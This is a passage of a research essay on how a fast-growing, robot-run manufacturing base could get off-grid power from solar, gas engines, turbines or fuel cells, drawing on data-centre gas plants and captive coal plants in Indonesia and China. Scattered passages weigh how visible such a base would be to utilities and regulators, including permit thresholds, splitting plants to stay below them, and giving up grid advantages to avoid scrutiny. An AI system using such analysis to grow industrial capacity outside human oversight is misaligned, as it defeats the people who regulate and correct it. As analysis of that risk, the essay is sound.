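Redwood Materials' *Redwood and Crusoe expand compute to 7x scale* says the project took just under four months to build. Used batteries also suit a base that wants to grow quickly, because carmakers' suppliers have already spent the energy to make them. But Latitude Media reports that battery experts doubt the approach will work at scale, since testing old cells is slow and expensive. Redwood receives about 20 GWh of battery material a year. A base that bought 1.7 GWh in its first year and doubled its purchases annually would need more than that in its fifth year.

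Estimates of the price of off-grid solar range from $104 to $330 per MWh. Ember's $104 is for the 97 percent supply in Las Vegas, using average world prices for equipment. Newkirk and colleagues estimate $270 to $330 for 99 percent availability in West Texas, with US equipment costs and a battery replacement after 13 years. Industrial power from the grid in Houston costs about $55 per MWh. Batteries have become cheaper since these solar estimates were made. pv magazine's *Analysis finds "anytime electricity" from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025) reports a later Ember estimate of $65 for each MWh that passes through storage. At $104 to $330 per MWh, a year's electricity for the 91 MW base would cost between $83 million and $263 million.

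A power source that can be built sooner can be worth a higher price. Newkirk and colleagues assume that a solar plant takes two years to permit and build, a gas plant about four, and a grid connection up to five. When they include the cost of computing lost during the wait, off-grid solar is the cheapest choice in 85 percent of US locations, or 55 percent if gas plants take only three years.

Data centre developers have mostly chosen gas, although Handmer predicted that by 2027 most data centres breaking ground would run mainly on solar power. Holbrook and colleagues report that even Google's very large solar and battery sites remain connected to the grid.

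### An island without spinning machines

Grids carry alternating current, which cycles back and forth 50 or 60 times a second. In a conventional power station, a heavy spinning turbine and generator set this rhythm. When a large motor starts and demand jumps, the spinning mass releases some of its energy and slows slightly. This effect, called inertia, gives the controls a few seconds to raise the output. Panels and batteries supply power through inverters, which have no spinning mass.

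Many inverters follow the voltage and frequency of the grid they feed, so they can't run alone. An off-grid plant needs grid-forming inverters, which set the voltage and frequency themselves and draw on a battery to hold them steady when demand changes.

Short circuits are the other problem. A circuit breaker detects one by the surge in current and cuts off the damaged section. According to Holbrook and colleagues, engines and turbines push five to ten times their rated current into a short circuit, but inverters' electronics limit them to between 1.2 and 2 times. On a main cable that already carries most of the plant's output, a surge that small can look like an ordinary heavy load, so the breaker may not trip and the fault can keep burning.

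A plant that runs only on inverters can get surge current and inertia from synchronous condensers, which are large generators that spin without an engine. They are mostly steel and copper, like large motors, so a base that can make motors could probably make these too.

Another option is to run everything on direct current, which panels, batteries and computer chips already use. Newkirk and colleagues find that wiring a data centre this way cuts the cost of its solar power by 18 percent on average, because it needs no inverters and wastes less electricity. But some of the breakers for large direct-current systems aren't on the market yet, and the researchers say a complete system of more than 100 MW still needs testing in practice.

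A factory is harder to wire for direct current than a data centre, which contains little besides chips and cooling. Aluminium smelting pots and the electronic drives in many modern motors already run on direct current, but motors that plug straight into an alternating-current supply would each need an inverter or a replacement.

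## Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

A natural gas generator works at night and through cloudy weeks, so a base that used gas wouldn't need the large batteries and spare panels of an off-grid solar plant. Gas plants also take far less energy to build than solar plants. But the base would need a steady supply of fuel and would have to buy or make new generators as fast as it grew.

Developers of AI data centres have been building private gas plants since about 2024. Their projects are the best evidence of how quickly a rich buyer can get hundreds of megawatts without a utility, and of the obstacles.

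### How the machines work

In a gas turbine, a compressor pushes air into a burner, where burning gas heats it. The hot gases expand through rows of blades and spin a shaft, which drives both the compressor and a generator. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to generate electricity. They are light and can change their output within minutes, and some fit on a truck trailer. Heavy-duty turbines are much larger and are built for power stations. Their exhaust is hot enough to boil water for a steam turbine, and this combined cycle generates about 50% more electricity from the same gas.

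Reciprocating engines work like car engines. A spark ignites gas and air in a cylinder, and the hot, expanding gas pushes a piston that turns a shaft.

A solid-oxide fuel cell generates electricity without a flame, using a hot ceramic plate with air on one side and fuel on the other. Oxygen crosses the plate as charged ions and reacts with the fuel, freeing electrons that flow back to the air side through a wire as an electric current. Because there is no flame, the cell produces very little nitrogen oxide, a cause of smog that US air permits limit.

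| Machine | Output of one unit (MW) | Gas energy that becomes electricity (percent) | Supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 115 | 35 to 40 | New orders wait until after 2030 |
| Heavy-duty turbine in a combined cycle | about 400, plus the steam turbine | 55 to 60 | New orders wait until after 2030 |
| High-speed engine | 0.5 to 4.5 | about 40 | Makers are expanding quickly |
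| Medium-speed engine | 5 to 20 | about 45 | Makers are expanding quickly |
| Solid-oxide fuel cell | about 0.3 | about 50 | One main maker, about 1 GW a year |

The turbine and engine sizes come from Holbrook and colleagues, and the efficiencies are rough, typical values.

Turbines are hard to get because utilities want the same machines. Cleanview reports that manufacturers quote waits as long as five to seven years. With a five-year wait, a base that doubles every year would have to order turbines for a factory 32 times its present size. Buyers can get turbines sooner by taking over someone else's place in the queue. One buyer who did this paid 16 percent more than the original price, or 46 percent more with all costs included. Another developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold power equipment.

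Engines are easier to buy. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with data centre orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. That is fast growth for an engine maker, but only about 23 percent a year.

A base could also try to make its own engines. A piston engine is mostly cast iron and steel, which a foundry and a good machine shop can handle. The hottest blades in a large modern turbine are single crystals of nickel alloy, and few foundries in the world can cast them.

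### An energy payback of about a month

In Binder's tables, today's mostly fossil-fuelled power generation has a payback time of 30 days, which allows a growth rate of 12 a year, or a doubling every three weeks. Oil and gas extraction has a payback time of 41 days and could double every four weeks. Both could grow far faster than the industries that make machines.

A rough calculation from weight gives a similar answer. If a gas engine plant, with its generators, transformers, pipes and foundations, weighs 50 kg per kilowatt and takes 20 MJ per kilogram to make, each kilowatt of capacity takes 1,000 MJ, or about 280 kWh. The plant generates that much in 12 days at full output. Binder's figure is longer, probably because it comes from dollar accounts.

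The energy payback time is so short because it leaves out the fuel. Each kilowatt of engine capacity burns about 22,000 kWh of gas a year, roughly 80 times the energy used to make the engine. A solar base has to power its growth from its own output, while a gas base draws on energy already stored in the ground.

With gas, the reinvested share for a yearly doubling is 0.69 × 30/365, or about 6 percent. The 100,000-tonne base would therefore need about 97 MW in total, compared with 300 MW when it made its own solar panels. If it bought its generators, it would need 91 MW.

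### How much gas the base would burn

Energy Transfer, a US pipeline company, has contracted to supply 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to a planned data centre campus called Nexus Hubbard. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that this is enough for about 750 MW of the engines on order there. The sum is simple:

- A thousand cubic feet of gas contains about 1.09 gigajoules (GJ, a thousand megajoules), so 150 million cubic feet contain about 164,000 GJ.
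- Spread over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is about 1,900 MW of heat.
- Engines that deliver 750 MW of electricity from it are about 40 percent efficient.

Each megawatt therefore takes about 200,000 cubic feet of gas a day, and the 91 MW base would need about 18 million if its whole load were electric. Furnaces that burned gas directly would need less. At $4 per million British thermal units, the fuel would cost about $28 million a year. Off-grid solar power for the same base would cost at least $83 million a year, although that price includes the solar plant and the gas figure covers only fuel.

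After three doublings, the base would use about as much gas as the Nexus Hubbard contract provides. After ten doublings, it would need almost 19 billion cubic feet a day, roughly a sixth of what US wells now produce.

### Pipelines, trucks and wells

An off-grid gas plant usually still depends on the gas network. The pipeline company knows where the plant is and how much gas it takes each day, much as an electric utility knows how much power a grid-connected site uses.

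A plant near a pipeline can't necessarily get gas from it. The buyer needs a firm contract, which reserves a maximum daily quantity between specific points and sometimes guarantees a minimum pressure. Under a cheaper interruptible contract, the pipeline company can cut deliveries when the line is full. Gas contracts therefore show which projects are serious. The air permit application for Nexus Hubbard covers 5,230 MW of generators, about seven times the capacity its contracted gas could fuel.

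How long a new gas branch line takes depends on where it runs. In Texas, a company building a line within the state mostly needs approval only from the Railroad Commission, which regulates pipelines there. But it has no right to force a purely private line across someone's land, so one unwilling owner can make it change the route. In Louisiana, a 13-mile line for new power stations that will supply a Meta data centre should take 19 months from the federal application to the first gas. The line can carry a billion cubic feet a day, enough for about 5,000 MW of engines.

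Trucks can bring gas before a pipeline is ready. Some power companies deliver compressed gas this way, a service they call a virtual pipeline. If one trailer carries 400,000 cubic feet, the 91 MW base would need about 45 deliveries a day, or one every half hour. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, trucked gas costs about four times as much as pipeline gas, and Oracle has run a data centre near Salt Lake City on it for more than a year. At that price the base's fuel bill would rise to about $110 million a year, which is still within the cost range for off-grid solar.

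Gas is also much easier to store than electricity. A week of fuel for the 91 MW base would fill about 5,800 cubic metres as liquefied gas, a little more than two Olympic swimming pools. Storing a week of electricity would take about 15 GWh of batteries, ten times as much as the solar design needed. A base with a full tank could run for a while if its supplier cut it off, but it would eventually need another delivery.

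A base could avoid the pipeline company by drilling its own wells beside the factories. A good new shale gas well can produce 10 million cubic feet a day or more at first, so two or three wells might be enough to start with. But a well's output typically falls by more than half in its first year, so a base that doubled annually would have to drill wells to replace the lost output as well as to supply its growth. It would also need the rights to the gas and a drilling permit.

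### What data centres have built so far

Developers have announced far more on-site gas power than they have built. In March 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF counted 2 GW of on-site gas generation running at data centres worldwide and another 114 GW planned across 115 projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Only about 7.5 GW of the planned capacity was under construction.

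By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for AI data centres, about 20 GW of which came in the second quarter of that year. They expect private plants to power about 3 GW of computing in the United States by the end of 2026, and that figure to more than double each year for several years.

Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* uses permits and satellite images to check what developers have done. It also forecasts 3 GW by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW a year later, depending on delays. Fermi America says its huge Project Matador is under construction, but the images show no noticeable activity for months, because Fermi can't raise the money without a tenant.

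Private gas plants could double every year for a while, the pace a self-expanding base would need, because their buyers take a growing share of what existing engine and turbine factories produce. A single base could also grow this way while it was small.

Data centre owners accept expensive, inefficient machines because computing earns so much. According to Holbrook and colleagues, a power plant for one gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion, while selling the output of AI models can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, about 20 days of revenue would pay for the plant. A base that kept everything it made would have no such revenue, so its owners would have to find the money for their first plant, perhaps a few hundred million dollars, elsewhere.

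OpenAI's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run off-grid on more than five hundred 4.25 MW engines. Vantage Data Centers has run a data centre in Virginia entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025. Neighbours a few hundred feet away compare the sound to jet engines.

### xAI's Colossus plants

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, was the first to build private gas plants for AI at this scale. It started its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, on its own turbines, and moved them into a backup role once the grid connection arrived. For Colossus 2, it chose a site in Memphis a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border and put the power plant on the other side, in Southaven. This moved the air permit from the Tennessee county that had handled Colossus 1 to a different state.

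In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines wouldn't need an air permit. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and each would stay for less than 12 months. By the following spring, the generators at xAI's two sites totaled 1.5 GW, according to Cleanview. In March 2026, Mississippi's Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines in Southaven.

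Trailer-mounted turbines and a helpful state government saved xAI a great deal of time. Its money also saved time, since it probably paid for the plant itself and didn't need to convince lenders. It also built on a former Duke Energy site, which presumably already had a gas line.

*xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on regulators' emails that showed 59 turbines without permits for Colossus 2 alone. Cleanview's images show nearly 60 turbines across both data centres, so the two counts don't quite match. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, and its complaint lists at least 27 turbines with a combined output of 495 MW.

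The US Justice Department tried to stop the lawsuit, but the court refused on 19 October. Days later, Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department has the right to end the case.

*xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown ruled on 30 October that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the lawsuit can go ahead. The NAACP wants pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. A company that earned anything like $100 billion per gigawatt might accept those fines in order to start early, but an order to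 switch the turbines off would hurt it much more.

The ruling came more than a year after xAI began to install the turbines, long enough for a base that doubled every year to double. But the plant was publicly known, and it could run only because Mississippi allowed it.

### Oracle's Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, in southern New Mexico, is a data centre campus that Oracle will lease for OpenAI's use. Its developers plan up to 2.45 GW of their own generation and have announced no plans to connect to the grid. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter*, a 2025 amendment to state law exempts private power systems like this one from the state's renewable energy requirements until 2035.

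Jupiter's developers started with gas turbines. Under federal rules, a plant that could emit more than 250 US tons a year of a pollutant generally has to go through a long review. The developers split the plant in two and asked for limits just below that threshold on each half. One half could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year if it ran all the time, and they offered to cap it at 248.9. State officials replied that they couldn't enforce a limit that close to the threshold, and the developers lowered the caps to 245 tons. The public submitted 7,155 comments, and the state decided to hold a hearing.

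On 27 April 2026, the developers withdrew both applications and switched the whole project to fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which would emit about 37 tons. The switch required a new permit application and made the project dependent on one supplier, which could then make about 1 GW of fuel cells a year and planned to reach 2 GW by the end of 2026.

The fuel cells still need gas. In January 2026, Transwestern, a subsidiary of Energy Transfer, applied to build a pipeline about 17.8 miles long that would deliver 400,000 dekatherms a day. A dekatherm is a million British thermal units, the heat in slightly less than a thousand cubic feet of gas. The pipeline would therefore supply about 4,900 MW of heat, enough to run 2,450 MW of fuel cells at full output if they are at least 50 percent efficient. The state refused the route twice, and the planned start date slipped from 15 August 2026 to 1 February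 2027, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026).

Holbrook and colleagues think even February is too early and expect the first gas in April or May 2027. They tracked 33 comparable pipelines, and federal regulators approved none of them before the public comment period closed. In October, New Mexico's attorney general called the federal review of the pipeline "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*).

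The pipeline would cost about $60 million, a tiny fraction of the campus's value of up to $165 billion. According to KANW (2026), a lawyer for the developer told officials that delay would cost her client $325 million a month from November.

Oracle is now considering trucking natural gas to Project Jupiter too (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). Supplying the whole campus this way would take nearly a thousand trailers a day, or one every 90 seconds, so trucks could realistically fuel only the first part of it.

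The air permit has also moved slowly. The state's Supreme Court paused the proceedings in August and unanimously let them continue in September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). In mid-October, Oracle and the developer changed the design again to cut the permitted emissions by about 35 percent (WebWire, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*). In early November, the state and the developers asked to postpone the public hearing (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*), and the buildings already standing still had no power.

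Permitting is much quicker in Texas. One developer there applied for a permit for 560 MW of fuel cells on 19 December 2025 and received it on 14 January 2026. The fee was $900.

A self-expanding base would face the same thresholds. With good pollution controls, engines might emit 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh. At that rate, a plant would reach 100 tons a year, the threshold for a federal operating permit, at about 104 MW, and 250 tons, the threshold for the full review, at about 259 MW. The 100,000-tonne base's power draw grows from 63 MW to 126 MW in its first year, so it would need the operating permit within that year and the full review after about two years. It could split its plants between separate sites, as Jupiter's developers tried to do on one campus, but regulators decide which generators count as a single source.

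### Running a gas plant without the grid

An isolated gas plant has only the inertia of its own machines to steady it when demand suddenly rises. On a 60-hertz system, the frequency then falls at a rate of

60 × ΔP / (2E) hertz per second

where ΔP is the jump in demand and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose a 100 MW turbine and its generator store 300 MJ at full speed, and demand jumps by 20 MW. The frequency then falls by 2 hertz per second. Even if the controls took only half a second to add fuel, it would already be 1 hertz too low, and US grids start to disconnect customers before it falls that far. On a large public grid, thousands of machines would share the same jump and hardly slow down at all.

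AI training constantly produces jumps like this. Thousands of chips calculate in step, then pause together to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls. Holbrook and colleagues report swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second at Colossus 1.

The swings can also damage the machines. The turbine turns one end of a shaft while the generator resists at the other, so each change in load twists the shaft slightly. The shaft has natural frequencies at which it twists back and forth, like a spring with a weight on each end. If the load swings at close to one of those frequencies, each twist adds to the last, and the metal wears out early. xAI responded by installing 150 MW of Tesla batteries, which can absorb the fast swings and steady the load on the turbines.

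Such plants now normally include batteries. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, which supplies power to data centres, said in July 2026 that its clients' battery capacity averages half of their gas capacity. For the 91 MW base, that would be about 45 MW of batteries. With one hour of storage, they would be about 3 percent of the size of the solar plant's batteries.

A factory's load is probably easier to supply than an AI data centre's, since thousands of robots and motors start and stop at different times and the changes largely cancel out. The main exception would be electric furnaces for melting scrap steel, whose power use changes abruptly as pieces of scrap collapse onto the electrodes. A base with such furnaces would need batteries for much the same reason as xAI.

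Modern gas turbines keep emissions low only above about half of their maximum output, or about 35 percent with upgrades. Below that, the controls have to change how the gas burns, and pollution rises sharply. Large turbines are therefore a poor fit for a base that doubles every year. A turbine sized for the December load would run at half power in January, right at the limit, and a 400 MW heavy-duty turbine would be far too big.

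With small engines, the base can add capacity as it grows. If it used 4.25 MW engines, the base would need 15 at the start of the year and 30 at the end, so it could add one about every three and a half weeks.

Small engines also make it cheaper to have spares. Suppose each machine is available 95 percent of the time and machines fail independently. A single 100 MW turbine would leave the base without power for 5 percent of the year, and the only remedy would be a second turbine. Running 91 MW on engines takes 22 of them. With four spares, at least 22 of the 26 would be available 99.1 percent of the time, and a fifth spare would raise that to 99.8 percent. The spare engines would add about a fifth to the plant's capacity, while a second turbine would double it.

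Engines also need regular maintenance, but a fast-growing base could put off much of it. Caterpillar puts the first overhaul at 20,000 running hours, or about two and a half years of nearly constant use. If the base doubled every year, fewer than a fifth of its engines would be that old.

Fuel cells have no spinning parts, so Bloom adds supercapacitors, which store a little electricity and can release it almost instantly while the cells catch up with demand. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of them, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW. Like solar panels, fuel cells deliver power through electronics that limit surge current, so an island running only on fuel cells would have the same trouble detecting short circuits.

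## Heavy industries that already run on their own power

Data centres make no physical goods, so their gas plants aren't evidence that a factory could grow on private power. Some heavy industries have generated their own electricity for decades, though few new American factories are planned that way. Enverus, an energy data company, forecasts that generators behind the meter will serve 25.5 GW of demand from new US industrial sites between 2026 and 2030. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) attributes 22.5 GW of this, or 88 percent, to data centres, which leaves 3 GW for every other kind of new plant. If the 100,000-tonne base doubled every year, it would need nearly that much in its sixth year.

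Enverus expects most of the gas generators at these sites to be engines, smaller turbines and fuel cells, because they can start running in 18 to 24 months, while a large combined-cycle plant can take 80 months. Even in 18 months, a manufacturing base that doubles every year would go through one and a half doublings.

China is encouraging factories to take wind and solar power over private lines, which it calls green power direct connection. By April 2026 the authorities had approved 99 projects with 34 GW of wind and solar capacity, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026). At a capacity factor of 25 percent, that capacity would supply 8.5 GW on average, almost three times the US forecast for everything except data centres. But developers may not build every approved project, and many of the factories will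 probably keep a grid connection.

The largest private supplies already running burn coal.

### Coal plants on Indonesia's nickel islands

Indonesia's nickel smelters melt ore in electric furnaces, mostly to make stainless steel. Many of them are in industrial parks on Sulawesi and the islands of North Maluku, far from the country's main power grid, and their largely Chinese owners built coal plants to supply them. *Out of sight, out of control* (Hasan and Hummer, 2026) counts 19.3 GW of coal plants in Indonesia that serve industry and have no connection to the national grid. The nickel industry accounts for 15.4 GW of this.

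The Weda Bay industrial park has 4.54 GW of its own generating capacity, and the Morowali park has 3.36 GW. A base that averaged 91 MW in its first year could double five times and still need less power than Weda Bay has now. So off-grid supply can run heavy industry day and night at a much larger scale than a new base would need.

The Weda Bay plants still need fuel from outside. If they run at 80 percent of capacity, they burn very roughly 40,000 tonnes of coal a day, enough to fill a large bulk carrier every two days. Indonesia mines most of its coal on other islands, so ships have to bring it.

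The nickel industry's coal plants grew from 7.16 GW in July 2023 to 11.6 GW a year later and 15.4 GW in July 2025. The growth rate over the two years is

r = ln(15.4 / 7.16) / 2 = 0.38 per year

which means a doubling every 22 months. Some of this growth happened earlier, though. Of the capacity that Hasan and Hummer's data added in the last year, 1.53 GW had started running between 2021 and 2023. If all of it was already running in July 2023, the industry started from 8.7 GW and took 29 months to double.

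Start-ups of captive coal plants have also slowed. Across all industries, owners started up 4.51 GW in 2023, 2.58 GW in 2024 and 0.76 GW in 2025 up to July. Subtracting these additions from the 19.3 GW total implies that the fleet grew by about 39 percent in 2023 and 16 percent in 2024. Another 3.6 GW was under construction.

Construction time is one reason growth wasn't faster. Hasan and Hummer report that the builder PowerChina set an international record by completing a captive coal plant for an alumina refinery 13 months after breaking ground. That is still longer than a one-year doubling time.

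A smelter can also run short of money and ore. Gunbuster Nickel Industry's Chinese parent company went bankrupt in late 2024, and work on the smelter's next 1.35 GW of coal plants effectively stopped. By August 2025, 12 of its 25 production lines were idle. The smelter was late paying its energy suppliers and struggled to get enough nickel ore.

### An aluminium maker that replaced the utility

Weiqiao, a Chinese textile company that became the world's largest aluminium producer, went further than the nickel smelters and became the main electricity supplier in its part of Shandong province. After a dispute in 2009, local officials let it replace State Grid, the state-owned utility, according to Slater's *Coal power and privilege*. By 2017 it had built about 14.4 GW of coal plants there, all since 2010. Residents of the area with about half of this capacity paid roughly half the province's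 average price for electricity.

Weiqiao chose when to run its own power plants. They averaged about 80 percent of capacity, compared with 59 percent for all of Shandong's coal and gas plants in 2016.

The group's aluminium subsidiary had 8.73 GW of its own power plants in 2017, which covered 82.75 percent of its electricity use, according to SMM's *Weiqiao Aluminum & Electricity Expands Capacity Rapidly* (2017). These figures are consistent with its smelting capacity of 4.91 million tonnes a year. At 15 kWh per kilogram, smelting that much would take an average of 8.4 GW. If the power plants ran at 80 percent of capacity, they would supply 7 GW, or 83 percent of that. The rest may have come from the group's other power plants.

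Estimates of the company's growth rate differ. SMM gives the subsidiary's aluminium capacity as 1.84 million tonnes in 2013 and 4 million in 2015. The subsidiary's listed parent, China Hongqiao, reported 4.03 million tonnes at the end of 2014 and 5.19 million a year later. Slater puts average growth between 2012 and 2015 at 31 percent a year.

| Industry and period | Change in capacity | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) |
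|---|---|---|---|
| Weiqiao aluminium, 2013 to 2015 (SMM) | 1.84 to 4.0 million tonnes a year | 0.39 | 21 |
| Indonesian nickel, coal plants, July 2023 to July 2025 | 7.16 to 15.4 GW | 0.38 | 22 |
| The same, with the late records moved back to 2023 | 8.7 to 15.4 GW | 0.29 | 29 |
| Weiqiao aluminium, 2015 only (China Hongqiao) | 4.03 to 5.19 million tonnes a year | 0.25 | 33 |
| All captive coal plants in Indonesia, 2010 to 2025 | about 0.9 to 19.3 GW | 0.20 | 41 |
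| Robot factories that double every year | | 0.69 | 12 |

The fastest of these industries grew at a continuous rate of 0.38 per year, a little over half the rate of robot factories that double every year, and only for two years. If it had kept up that rate for five years, it would have grown almost sevenfold, while the robot factories would grow 32-fold.

Building power plants took too little energy to hold these industries back. At Binder's 30-day energy payback time for today's power generation, a fleet growing at 0.38 a year needs about 3 percent of its output to build new plants. Demand was a more likely limit. World demand for aluminium grew by about 5 percent a year while Weiqiao grew by 31 percent, so the company had to take most of its new sales from competitors. A manufacturing base that used its own output to grow wouldn't have this problem.

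Weiqiao also depended on the goodwill of officials. Its aluminium business employed about 160,000 people in the district, and local financial institutions provided more than half of the group's credit. In 2016, the local environmental bureau ordered Weiqiao to stop production lines with a capacity of 3.6 million tonnes a year, but production apparently continued. In July 2017, the provincial government declared 2.68 million tonnes of Weiqiao's capacity illegal and ordered the company to close that capacity immediately.

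Weiqiao's electricity never passed through State Grid's network, so officials relied on the company to report how much it used. In 2015, they found that it had misreported its electricity and coal use. The correction raised the reported electricity use of China's non-ferrous metals industry by 25 percent, in a year when the industry's production grew by less than 7 percent.

### An ammonia plant that follows the wind

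Wind and solar power can also run heavy industry off-grid if the factory can adjust its output to the weather. At Chifeng in Inner Mongolia, the Chinese wind turbine maker Envision makes ammonia, which is used mainly for fertiliser. Ma's *World's largest green hydrogen-ammonia project starts operations in Inner Mongolia* reports that the plant has no connection to the national grid and can make 320,000 tonnes a year. According to Notebookcheck, the plant is powered by 1.43 GW of wind and solar capacity with 680 MWh of storage.

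Making ammonia from water, air and electricity takes roughly 10 MWh per tonne, so at full production the plant would use about 365 MW on average. Fully charged batteries could supply that load for less than two hours, compared with 17 hours for the solar plant in Las Vegas.

The plant needs so little storage because its machines can speed up and slow down. Electrolysers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen, use more electricity when the wind is strong. Another unit uses surplus power to turn nitrogen from the air into a liquid that is easy to keep in tanks. In effect, the plant stores much of its energy as chemicals. Envision says that its control system also uses weather forecasts to balance supply and demand, and that grid-forming batteries keep the network stable.

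A self-expanding base could copy this for some processes. If it made iron with hydrogen instead of coal, for instance, its electrolysers could vary their output with the sunlight and fill tanks with hydrogen for the night, though batteries would still be better for its machine shops.

Wind and solar power at Chifeng cost less than 0.2 yuan per kWh (about $28 per MWh) during the trial phase, according to Fan (2025), *What Does the Isolated Power Supply Mode Mean?*. This is well below the local industrial price, though it probably excludes storage. Factories with their own isolated grids also avoid public grid fees. Waits for a grid connection also give some wind and solar developers a reason to look for such customers. At the end of 2023, more than 10 GW of solar plants in one prefecture of Qinghai province were waiting to be connected.

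Envision comes closer than the other companies to making its own power supply. *Envision* (Rouwenhorst, 2025) describes a plant that uses the company's own technology for wind power, batteries, electrolysis and ammonia production. But the company's turbine factories are elsewhere and have to buy steel, copper and chips.

Envision plans to add 300,000 tonnes of annual capacity by 2027 and another 900,000 by 2028, for a total of 1.52 million tonnes. Capacity would then double about every year and a half. According to the company, the first phase began operating in July 2025 and made its first full commercial delivery, to South Korea, in March 2026.

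### Two owners that turned to the public grid

The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had its own power station because the public grid supplied only 60 hertz and the plant's engineers needed a range of frequencies. The plant enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project by pumping a uranium gas through thousands of barriers. Construction began before the engineers knew how fast the compressors would have to turn, and the speed of the compressor motors depended on the frequency of the current. The station they built could vary the frequency between 45 and 65 hertz and also supply a constant 120, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*.

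Workers broke ground on 1 June 1943, and the first turbine was running by 15 April 1944, ten and a half months later. The finished station had three coal-fired boilers and 14 generators totaling 238 MW, more than two and a half times the 91 MW the base needs. According to the Historical Marker Database, it was the largest steam power station ever built at one time.

Trains brought the coal, and the yard could hold 250,000 tons, enough by a rough calculation for nearly three months at full output. The station also sent steam to S-50, a neighbouring uranium plant that needed heat more than electricity, so one private plant could serve two different processes.

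Even during the war, Oak Ridge drew power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, as well as from its own station. The TVA power went mainly to Y-12, the site's other large enrichment plant. Reed found in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 percent of US electricity at its wartime peak in August 1945, not one-seventh, as is popularly claimed. TVA's generating capacity grew from 1,493 MW in November 1942 to 2,507 MW in August 1945. Even at that wartime rate, it would have taken 44 months to double.

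K-25 later moved to the public grid. All but one of its sections proved able to run at 60 hertz, so most of the plant no longer needed a special supply. In 1949 the government also asked for a fourfold increase in the country's enrichment capacity, and TVA opened a 1,398 MW coal plant nearby in 1954 and 1955, largely to supply Oak Ridge. By 1960, TVA was providing much of the site's electricity. The operators began to shut down their own station in the mid-1960s and had removed its boilers and turbines by 1967.

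Weiqiao's aluminium business has turned to a public grid for a different reason. By the end of 2025 it had moved 2.176 million tonnes of annual smelting capacity to Yunnan, in south-west China, according to SMM's *Hongqiao Holdings Relocates 2.176M mt Electrolytic Aluminum Capacity to Yunnan by End-2025* (2026). The company mainly wanted low-carbon electricity, and Yunnan's grid is more than 90 percent renewable, according to Mission Possible Partnership's *China Hongqiao Group*.

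The new smelters use less than 12.4 MWh per tonne of aluminium. At that rate, the relocated capacity would draw about 3 GW. The company also installed 2 GW of its own solar panels in Yunnan in 2025, but these would supply about a tenth of that load on average.

The move made the smelters depend on the local utility. SMM reports that whether the company moves more of them depends on the stability and cost of the power supply. Hongqiao Holdings proposes to sell new shares to pay for wind and solar farms in Yunnan, partly to secure electricity for its smelters (*2026 Feasibility Analysis Report on the Plan for Issuing Shares*).

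K-25 and Weiqiao both had working power plants, but both turned to a grid that could offer more or cleaner electricity. Neither had a reason to hide from the utility. A base that wanted to avoid scrutiny might put up with dirtier or more expensive power for longer, but it would give up the same advantages of the grid.

### Workers, equipment and permission

All of these industries used a lot of human labour. K-25 employed 12,000 workers, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*. Planners had designed the town of Oak Ridge for 13,000 people, but by the summer of 1944 about 50,000 lived there. A base run by robots wouldn't have to house a workforce, which might make a remote site easier to develop. The site would still need roads or a port. Contractors at K-25 struggled with primitive roads when bringing in materials for the power station, according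 to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

The equipment also came from a much larger economy. The nickel parks could double their power supply in about two years because China already had boiler and turbine factories and companies that knew how to install the equipment. The growth rates in the table therefore show how fast a buyer with enough money can add private power. A base that made its own boilers and turbines would also have to expand the factories for them, which none of these industries has tried.

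Each owner had a government's support, or at least its tolerance. The US government built K-25, and Envision needed land for its wind and solar farms in Inner Mongolia. Indonesia has restricted new coal plants since 2022, but it exempts captive plants that serve projects it considers nationally strategic, so the nickel parks could keep building. Some projects still get stuck. One alumina company has a permit for a 160 MW coal plant in the Riau Islands but can't start building because the site overlaps with a navy training area.

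## What the base must keep buying as it grows

The Indonesian nickel parks and Weiqiao could order boilers and turbines from industries much larger than themselves. A self-expanding base could do the same at first. But if it doubled every year, its orders would double too, until its suppliers couldn't fill them.

### Seven doublings, on gas or on sunlight

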